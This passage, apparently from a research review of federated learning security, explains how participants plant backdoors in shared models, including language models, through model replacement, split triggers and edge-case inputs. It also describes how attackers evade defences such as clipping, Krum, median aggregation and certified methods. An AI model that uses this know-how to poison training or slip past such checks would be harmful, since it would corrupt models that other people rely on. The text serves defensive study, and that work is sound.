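Scaled updates also produced durable backdoors in language models. Dao and colleagues used model replacement to backdoor a next-word predictor trained on Reddit data and a model that classifies tweets as positive or negative. Both backdoors worked more than 95% of the time and stayed at that level for 200 rounds after the attack. However, the attacker again controlled 10% of the participants, which in the Reddit task means more than 8,000 people's accounts.

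### Splitting a trigger between attackers

An attacker who controls several participants can give each of them a different part of the trigger. In the distributed backdoor attack (DBA), which Xie and colleagues published in 2020, four participants each train on one piece of a pattern, and the attacker later presents the whole pattern. They reported that this was more effective, more persistent and harder to detect than having one participant train on the complete trigger.

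In that comparison, the distributed attack has both more trigger pieces and more attackers. Lian and colleagues separated these two factors in 875 training runs, most with four attackers among 100 participants and ten participants per round. They compared one attacker using the complete trigger, four attackers each using the complete trigger, and four attackers each using one piece.

Most of the advantage came from adding attackers, which raised attack success in every configuration, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average. With the number of attackers fixed and both methods equally well tuned, the effect of splitting the trigger ranged from a 16.5-point drop in attack success to an 18.5-point gain.

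They also recreated one of DBA's experiments, in which each attacker submits one scaled update. After 100 rounds of honest training, four attackers who each used a piece of the trigger kept a success rate 8.5 points higher than a single attacker who submitted one update, but four attackers who each used the complete trigger kept one 22.8 points higher. A single attacker who submitted four updates came within 6.1 points of the four with the complete trigger, so the number of malicious updates seems to matter more than how many participants send them.

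Splitting can still help if the pieces are far apart. In DBA the pieces are close together in one corner of the image. On CIFAR-10, after 100 honest rounds, the split backdoor was 9.6 points behind the complete one with that layout, but 16.6 points ahead with one piece in each corner. Lian and colleagues changed both the distance between the pieces and their position, so it isn't clear which caused the improvement.

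Splitting the trigger also changes what the model learns. None of the models that Lian and colleagues trained needed every piece to activate the backdoor, although Dao and colleagues describe distributed backdoors as working that way. The best single piece typically worked 86% as often as the full trigger in models trained on separate pieces, compared with 19% in models trained on the complete trigger. Four attackers with four pieces therefore plant several overlapping backdoors, any of which may work by itself.

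Random selection may weaken a split attack, because the server can leave out attackers who hold some pieces of the trigger for many rounds. Xie and colleagues avoided this in their repeated attacks by including all the attackers in every round. When Dao and colleagues selected attackers at random, the split trigger worked 37.8% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 0.2% on FEMNIST, compared with 58.2% and 65.2% for a fixed pattern. The amount of training each attacker does may also matter. Lian and colleagues found that split triggers often failed in small networks when attackers made two passes over their data, but usually succeeded with four or six.

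### Can honest training absorb a backdoor?

With enough honest participants, a backdoor might fade before the attacker gets another turn. *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2026) calculates how likely this is when trainers update a shared model one at a time. Unlike in federated averaging, no honest updates dilute a malicious one in the same step, but in both settings later honest training can weaken the backdoor.

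Let $p$ be the chance that the next trainer is malicious and $q=1-p$ the chance that it is honest. Planting the backdoor takes $\tau$ malicious steps, and it then survives up to $\pi$ honest steps in a row. Any malicious step in the meantime restores it to full strength, so removing it takes $\pi+1$ consecutive honest steps. The expected wait for such a run is

$$\mu_A=\frac{1-q^{\pi+1}}{p\,q^{\pi+1}}$$

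After that, the attacker has to restore the backdoor. This takes $1/p$ steps on average if honest steps never undo a partly planted backdoor, and $1/p^\tau$ steps if a single honest step undoes it completely. If $\mu_I$ is the average time needed to restore the backdoor, it works for a fraction $\mu_A/(\mu_A+\mu_I)$ of the time in the long run.

For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, Seddik and colleagues set $\tau$ to 2 and $\pi$ to 27, based on their experiments. With these values, the formulas give the following results.

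| Share of malicious trainers | Expected steps until the backdoor fades | Share of time that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 537 million | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 181 | 64% to 95% |
| 1% | 32.5 | 0.3% to 25% |
| 0.1% | 28.4 | 0.003% to 2.8% |

Honest training therefore defends well against a very small group of attackers but is almost useless against a large one. If the attacker controls 10% of participants, as Dao and colleagues assume, it usually gets another turn before the backdoor fades. These numbers depend heavily on $\pi$, and some newer federated backdoors last for hundreds of rounds instead of 27.

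The experimental results match the formulas at the top of the table. When half of 100 trainers were malicious, attack success was 99.5% after 10,000 steps, close to the 99.8% in a comparison run without the honest trainers. Success fell to 7.2% when the model's owner also checked 10% of the steps and chose trainers less often after catching them cheating.

### How many participants could an attacker really control?

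Researchers often assume that the attacker controls a larger share of participants than seems possible in a large phone network. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021), which has two co-authors from Google, argues that an attacker could realistically poison the data of at most 0.1% of devices. It puts the limit for model poisoning at 0.01%, because the attacker has to break into each device and change how it trains.

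The table compares this limit with the experiments. The last row applies the limit to a system of the kind Sun and colleagues consider realistic, with 10 million phones and up to 1,000 selected per round.

| Setting | Participants the attacker controls | Selected per round | Average malicious updates per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 1 of 100 (1%) | 10 | 0.1 |
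| Bagdasaryan and colleagues, Reddit | 8 of 83,293 (0.01%) | 100 | 0.01 |
| Lian and colleagues, main experiments | 4 of 100 (4%) | 10 | 0.4 |
| Dao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 10 of 100 (10%) | 10 | 1 |
| Dao and colleagues, FEMNIST | 355 of 3,550 (10%) | 30 | 3 |
| Phone network at the 0.01% limit | 1,000 of 10 million | 1,000 | 0.1 |

An attacker at the 0.01% limit would still take part in about one round in ten, which is frequent enough for model replacement unless the server restricts large updates. A single unscaled malicious update among 1,000 would have almost no effect. The lifespans in Dao and colleagues' table come from attackers who supply a tenth of all updates, so they probably overstate the threat that attackers who don't scale their updates pose to a phone network.

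Controlling 1,000 phones is expensive but possible. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that buying them would cost about $25 each, or $25,000 in total, plus the work of altering each phone's software and avoiding detection. For a keyboard app with a billion installations, controlling 0.01% would mean buying 100,000 phones for $2.5 million. They add that anyone who had broken into that many phones could make money more directly by stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud. Their experiments concern attacks that reduce overall accuracy, so only the cost estimates, not the measured damage, are relevant to backdoors.

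Fake participants would be much cheaper than compromised real ones if the system let them in. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) prices a fake participant at $1 and a compromised one at $100. To make up 5% of a system with about 3,400 participants, an attacker would pay $179 for fake participants or $17,000 for compromised ones. The compromised participants lowered accuracy by 3.03 points, compared with 1.44 for the fake ones. This attack again targeted overall accuracy, and a backdoor attacker who can scale updates might need only a few participants of either kind.

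Whether an attacker can plausibly add fake participants depends on who can enrol. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that a large service already blocks fake accounts. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) proposes a registry of approved identities for training on medical data. An attacker can create any number of accounts, but the registry rejects them and the server discards their updates.

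In a small federation of hospitals or banks, unlike a phone network, every member usually takes part in every round. One compromised member out of ten then supplies 10% of the updates in each round, the same share as in Dao and colleagues' tests. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning unlikely in such federations because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. That is a reasonable argument about motive and opportunity, but they did not measure how often attackers break into such organisations. An identity registry would keep out a fake hospital but would not stop an attacker who had taken over a real hospital's computers.

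## Can the server block a malicious participant without losing accuracy?

A server can block many malicious participants, but doing so usually reduces accuracy or privacy. Secure aggregation protects privacy by hiding individual updates, but the defences that do best in recent tests mostly need to compare those updates. They can also reject honest participants whose data is unusual. Defences that need only the combined update protect privacy better but stop fewer attacks.

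### What secure aggregation hides

The server can look for malicious updates by examining each one before averaging them. But an update reveals a lot about the participant's data, possibly enough to reconstruct some of their messages or photographs. Secure aggregation protects this data by letting the server see only the total of all the updates, which also prevents it from examining each one.

In the usual method, each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three participants want to change a weight by 0.02, 0.03 and 0.30. After masking, the server might receive 5.12, −8.47 and 3.70. Each number reveals nothing by itself, but they add up to 0.35, the correct total. The server can't tell that the third participant supplied most of the change.

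Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that a server using secure aggregation provably cannot detect an unusual update unless the protocol includes a check for one, and the protocol of the time had no such check. The server can still test the global model after each round, as in BaFFLe, or alter that model.

### Why honest updates can look suspicious

Even a server that sees every update cannot simply reject the inaccurate ones. Participants have small, differing datasets, so each local model tends to overfit its owner's data and do worse on everyone else's. Averaging the models evens out these faults. A keyboard app that rejected every local model scoring below the global one could lose the update from someone who writes mostly about sailing, along with sailing vocabulary that no one else could supply. The attacker's model might pass, because the attacker trains it to be accurate on ordinary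 inputs.

### Clipping and noise

Clipping limits how far one participant can move the global model. The norm of an update $u$, written $\lVert u\rVert$, is its overall size, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The server sets a limit $S$ and multiplies each update by

$$\min\left(1,\frac{S}{\lVert u\rVert}\right)$$

With a limit of $S=15$, clipping halves an update of norm 30 and leaves one of norm 10 unchanged. This counters model replacement, which relies on a greatly enlarged update. The update that planted "pasta from Astoria is delicious" had a norm of 53.3, so the same limit would shrink it to 28% of its size.

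If the server clips each update to a norm of at most $S$ and averages $m$ of them, one attacker can shift the average by at most $S/m$. With 1,000 participants and $S=15$, that is 0.015. Fifty attackers pushing in the same direction could shift it by 0.75.

The server may also add a small random number to every weight after averaging. This noise can mask the slight weight changes that carry a backdoor, but it also degrades what the model has learned from honest participants. Clipping and noise are the two main steps of differentially private training, which aims to make the finished model almost independent of any one participant's data. Protecting privacy normally requires much more noise than these defences use.

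Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested clipping updates and adding noise on their word predictor, with 1,000 participants per round. The backdoor remained effective when the attacker controlled at least 5% of them. The server tells everyone the clipping limit, so the attackers could keep their updates just inside it. For five of the ten backdoor sentences, the malicious model exceeded a limit of 15, but some of the others worked very well. With noise of 0.1, ten times the level in their clipping tests, the attack still succeeded 25% of the time. Settings strict enough to stop the attack also greatly reduced the model's ordinary accuracy.

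Fifty malicious participants in one round is a lot for a phone network, which would have about one every ten rounds under Shejwalkar and colleagues' limit. The 5% result is therefore more relevant to small federations and to systems that let in fake accounts.

### Krum and the median

The Krum method selects one update instead of averaging them all. For each update, the server adds up the distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, where $n$ is the number of updates and $f$ is the number of malicious updates the method should tolerate. The server then uses the update with the lowest total to produce the next global model. A variant, Multi-Krum, averages several of the updates with the lowest totals.

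A greatly enlarged update is far from all the others, so Krum rejects it. But Krum can help an attacker who stays close to the current global model. Suppose honest updates all have norm $r$ and point in unrelated directions. Any two are then about $1.4r$ apart, but an update close to zero is only about $r$ away from each. Krum would choose the update close to zero. Because Krum keeps only the update it chooses, no honest updates would dilute a backdoor in it. In a simulated round with 1,000 participants, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that an attacker who controlled a tiny fraction of the participants had a high chance of getting a malicious update chosen.

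Krum also excludes honest participants with unusual data. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang and colleagues divided photographs of Southwest Airlines planes between an attacker, who labelled them "truck", and ten honest participants, who labelled them correctly. Krum never selected an update from any of these 11 participants. Multi-Krum occasionally did, but only when several of the ten honest participants took part in the same round.

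In another experiment, one honest participant had 588 correctly labelled pictures of planes from WOW, a different airline. Krum blocked the attacker's backdoor but also rejected this participant, so the global model was bad at recognising WOW planes. Without a defence, the model learned both the WOW planes and the backdoor. The loss would barely change average accuracy on ordinary test images, which contain no WOW planes.

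The server can also replace the average with the median, taken separately for each weight. If five participants want to change a weight by −0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 30, the average is 6.01 but the median is 0.02, so the enlarged update has almost no effect.

The median can also discard what the model would learn from only a few participants. If five of 100 participants write about Astoria and the other 95 leave the weights for that word almost unchanged, the median change is close to zero. This probably explains part of the accuracy loss that Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured. With no attacker present, their word predictor chose the right word 19.3% of the time when the server used averages and 16.2% when it used medians, a loss of about one in six correct predictions. The median is also incompatible with the usual form of secure aggregation, which can only compute sums.

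Defences that score updates are also vulnerable to an attacker who knows the scoring method and can train a model to get a good score.

### The dispute over clipping and mild noise

Sun and colleagues were more optimistic about clipping. In their handwritten-digit tests, one of the 30 participants in each round was malicious. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a norm below 2, so a clipping limit of 3 left nearly all of them unchanged. That limit stopped the attack with almost no effect on ordinary accuracy. A limit of 5 was too loose by itself, but adding a little noise weakened the backdoor without much harm to the main task.

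Wang and colleagues replied in 2020 with edge-case backdoors, whose triggers are rare but natural inputs. They tested five defences: clipping, mild noise, Krum, Multi-Krum and a version of the median that treats each update as a whole. One attacker took part in every tenth round. An attacker who controlled the training procedure and kept each update within a chosen size got past all five. An attacker who could only poison data got past clipping and the median, but Krum and Multi-Krum stopped this attacker in the image test. Strong enough noise weakened the backdoor, but it also reduced accuracy on ordinary images and reduced it even more on correctly labelled Southwest planes.

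They also proved a result that helps explain why limiting the size of updates may not be enough. Suppose that changing some inputs by at most $\varepsilon$ makes a network give the attacker's answers. Then, under certain conditions, changing the weights $W$ of one layer to $W'$ can produce those answers without altering the inputs, and the required change satisfies

$$\lVert W-W'\rVert\leq\varepsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{k}}{\rho}$$

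Here $k$ is the number of backdoored inputs, and $\rho$ measures how distinct the clean and backdoored inputs are inside the network. A network that is easy to fool with small changes to its inputs therefore has a backdoored version with similar weights. The theorem shows that such weights exist, but not that one participant among many can always reach them.

The two sets of results are compatible because the attacks differ. In Sun and colleagues' tests, honest participants held correctly labelled examples of the targeted digits, while in Wang and colleagues' main tests, only the attacker held pictures of the targeted kind. Clipping still lets an attacker change the model slightly in each round, and with a rare trigger these changes can accumulate because honest training does not undo them. The attack was weaker but still fairly strong when honest participants held half of the rare pictures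 with correct labels.

*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeated Sun and colleagues' experiment and extended it to text. On handwritten characters, clipping updates to a limit of 5 and adding mild noise reduced the backdoor's success from about 88% to 16%, with little effect on ordinary accuracy. On Reddit comments, three backdoors still worked about 60% to 70% of the time with a limit of 10. How well clipping works therefore seems to depend heavily on the task. Participants could instead add enough noise to their own updates to protect their privacy, but in one such setting accuracy on the handwritten characters was only 62%, compared with about 90% with clipping alone.

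### What a certified defence guarantees

The defences so far come with test results but no guarantee. *CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proposed a defence with a guarantee. For a particular test input, it can certify that the model gives the same answer it would have given without the attack, provided the trigger is small enough.

In each round, the server averages the updates as usual, clips the weights of the resulting global model and adds noise. After training, it makes 1,000 noisy copies of the model and uses their most common answer as the prediction. If one answer wins by a wide margin, a small change in the original weights could not have altered the prediction. The server needs only the combined update, so the method should work with secure aggregation.

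The guarantee holds for triggers up to a certain size, called the certified radius. If all attackers behave alike, and leaving out a factor that is practically 1 in the experiments, the radius is

$$\frac{\sigma}{R\,L\,p\,\gamma\,\tau\,\mu\,r}\;\sqrt{\frac{-\ln\left(1-(\sqrt{v_A}-\sqrt{v_B})^2\right)}{2}}$$

- $\sigma$ is the amount of noise added in the round of the attack.
- $R$ is the number of attackers, $p$ is the weight each has in the average, and $\gamma$ is the factor by which they scale their updates.
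- $\tau$ is the number of local training steps, $\mu$ is the local learning rate, and $r$ is the share of poisoned examples in each batch.
- $L$ limits how much a change in an example can alter the gradient.
- $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the shares of noisy copies that vote for the most common answer and the runner-up.

More noise gives a larger radius but a less accurate model. Doubling the number of attackers, or the factor by which they scale their updates, halves the radius.

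Xie and colleagues' standard test on digit images has 20 participants and one attacker, who scales a single update by 10. If 70% of the noisy copies vote for one digit and 10% for the runner-up, the radius is about 1.3. With black as 0 and white as 1, turning one black pixel white is a change of size 1 and turning two white is a change of about 1.4, so the guarantee would cover a one-pixel trigger but not a two-pixel one. Scaling by 10 only half replaces the model in a system of this size. Full replacement takes a factor of 20, which reduces the radius to about 0.64, too small to cover even a one-pixel trigger.

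The guarantee has other limits. The proof assumes a convex loss, where every local minimum is also a global minimum, but deep networks do not have convex losses. Xie and colleagues tested only logistic regression, a single-layer model. The main theorem covers attackers who all act in the same round, and the server has to assume how many there are and how much they scale their updates. The theorem allows for changes to both an image and its label, but the value of $L$ in the experiments accounts only for changes to the image. Xie and colleagues suggest treating an edge-case backdoor as a change to the whole image, but such a change would usually be far larger than the radii in this example.

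A different method, by Cao and colleagues, certifies predictions against a given number of malicious participants instead of a given trigger size. Xie and colleagues say it requires training hundreds of federated models.

### Combining two kinds of defence

*Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains why single defences keep failing. It classifies attacks by how much the malicious updates differ from the honest ones. Clipping, Krum and similar methods stop updates that differ a lot but let through those that differ a little. Fine-tuning the global model on clean data erases the weak backdoors that small differences produce, but cannot remove a strong one without damaging the model. An attacker facing only one kind of defence can choose an attack that it handles badly. If the server uses both kinds, only attacks with intermediate differences can still succeed, and perhaps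 none can.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 with 20 participants and an unusually powerful attacker, who knows the defence and sees every honest update before submitting its own. The server had 2,000 clean images for fine-tuning, slightly fewer than the average participant. The table shows how many malicious participants it took to break each defence, with and without fine-tuning. "More than 8" means the defence held in every test, and the figures beside it are for eight malicious participants.

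| Defence | Attackers needed, alone | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Attackers needed, with fine-tuning | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 99.6% | 83.0% | 1 | 87.5% | 79.0% |
| Clipping | 1 | 90.5% | 87.9% | 4 | 67.9% | 83.5% |
| Krum | 1 | 97.3% | 78.9% | More than 8 | 26.9% | 76.0% |
| Median of group averages | 2 | 99.8% | 83.5% | 2 | 84.7% | 79.1% |
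| FLAME | 2 | 55.6% | 82.2% | More than 8 | 13.7% | 74.9% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | 98.9% | 76.2% | More than 8 | 35.5% | 79.6% |

FLAME groups updates by direction, clips the ones it accepts and adds noise. Multi-Metrics ranks updates by three measures of distance and keeps the top 30%.

No defence used alone survived more than a few attackers, while three of the combinations withstood eight out of 20. Fenaux and colleagues describe these three as undefeated, but they seem to count a defence as broken only when the attack succeeds about 50% of the time. With Multi-Metrics, the trigger still worked on more than a third of images, which would be a serious weakness in a traffic-sign reader or a face-recognition lock.

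They also call the loss of accuracy minimal. With eight attackers and no defence, the model classified 84.6% of clean images correctly, so the three combinations lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. That seems a substantial loss for a system that may never face an attack.

When participants had different mixtures of classes, the same three combinations again withstood eight attackers. Attack success ranged from 12.6% for FLAME to 37.9% for Multi-Metrics, and clean accuracy ranged from 70.1% to 74.3%. When the eight attackers used simpler, older methods, including Neurotoxin and split triggers, attack success was usually only 3% to 4%. The exception was model replacement against Krum with fine-tuning, which reached 21.7%.

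A real attacker would rarely see everyone else's updates first, so in that respect these tests probably overstate the danger. But Fenaux and colleagues' list of attacks does not include Wang and colleagues' edge-case backdoors. Fine-tuning on a small sample of ordinary images might do little against those, because the sample is unlikely to contain the rare inputs they target.

### Results from 2026

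Newer evaluations report higher clean accuracy, but against less powerful attackers. The table covers tests in which participants had different mixtures of data.

| Evaluation | Malicious participants | Defence | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BackDFL* | 15% | Multi-Krum, FLAME or SPP | At least 94% | About 16% to 21% |
| *BackDFL* | 15% | Clipping, mild noise or DeepSight | At least 94% | Up to 84% |
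| FedBBA, traffic signs | Up to 30% | FedBBA | 94.6% to 98.1% | 1.1% to 11.0% |
| *Hammer and Anvil*, CIFAR-10 | 40% | Three combinations with fine-tuning | 70.1% to 74.3% | 12.6% to 37.9% |

The clean accuracies come from different tasks, so they do not show which defence costs the least.

*BackDFL* (Bouchiha, Blanc and Han, 2026) compared existing defences under the same conditions, against attackers who poisoned a quarter of their own data. Multi-Krum did well, although Wang and colleagues had bypassed it six years earlier. Some attacks in the benchmark adapt their triggers to the model, but apparently none is tailored to Multi-Krum's scoring rule. *FAROS* (2026) found both Multi-Krum and mild noise seriously inadequate against more sophisticated attacks. A good result for Multi-Krum therefore depends on the attacker not having prepared for it.

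Bouchiha and colleagues focused mainly on federated learning without a central server, where participants exchange models directly with their neighbours. No one sees all the updates, so defences borrowed from centralised systems have fewer to compare. Those defences and the ones designed for decentralised networks both failed with as few as 15% malicious participants, especially when participants' data differed.

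FedBBA, from *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory*, gives each participant a reputation. The server projects the updates onto a line chosen to make outliers stand out, then groups the results. It lowers the reputation of participants in the suspicious group, which gives their updates less weight. In the tests, the server chose 40 of 300 participants per round, and each participant had examples of only some types of traffic sign. After 100 rounds, FedBBA's clean accuracy was close to that of an undefended model, and the backdoor worked between 24% and 76% of the time under two rival defences.

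The 11% upper figure may be optimistic. FedBBA's reputation score gives equal weight to a participant's history and to how much its gradients vary. In a separate test of these weights, the attack success rate was 16% with the equal split and up to 45% with other splits. The attackers could choose how much of their data to poison in response to the defence, but the tests do not seem to include attackers who train their updates to look normal in the projection.

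Some newer work tries to reject fewer honest participants. The defence in *FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) compares participants' gradients, then looks for anomalies in particular layers, and readmits participants flagged by mistake. The paper reports that the defence wrongly flagged fewer than 10% of honest participants, compared with 31% to 32% for the closest method of similar effectiveness, and that attack success stayed below 2.1% in all tests with varied data.

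*FL-PBM* (2026) reports nearly 0% attack success and about 90% clean accuracy on varied German traffic signs after 200 rounds. Its method acts before local training begins, so it could help honest participants who have unknowingly collected poisoned data. However, an attacker who controls a device's software could presumably skip this step.

### Checking updates without revealing them

Secure aggregation hides each participant's update from the server, so the server has to trust participants to clip their own updates, which a malicious participant would not do. A zero-knowledge proof lets a participant show that its update is within the clipping limit without revealing the update.

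Sun and colleagues wrote in 2019 that making these proofs efficient enough for federated learning was an active research problem. Fenaux and colleagues now describe clipping as efficient to implement with such proofs. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) notes that practical systems keep the proven statements simple because participants' devices have to do the extra computation. Proofs can also show that a participant carried out a training step correctly, but a correct step on poisoned data still produces a poisoned update.

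Clipping, which limits the size of each participant's update, is a weak defence by itself. In Fenaux and colleagues' tests, a single attacker among 20 participants defeated it. The server can add fine-tuning and keep secure aggregation, because fine-tuning needs only the global model. However, clipping with fine-tuning failed against four attackers among 20. The three combinations that withstood eight attackers all required the server to compare individual updates, which secure aggregation hides.

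Trusted hardware, which Google already uses to train its keyboard models, might let a server make such comparisons privately. In principle, a program running on it could apply a filter such as FLAME to individual updates and release only the combined result. The people running the server would not see any individual update, but the filter could still reject honest participants with unusual data.
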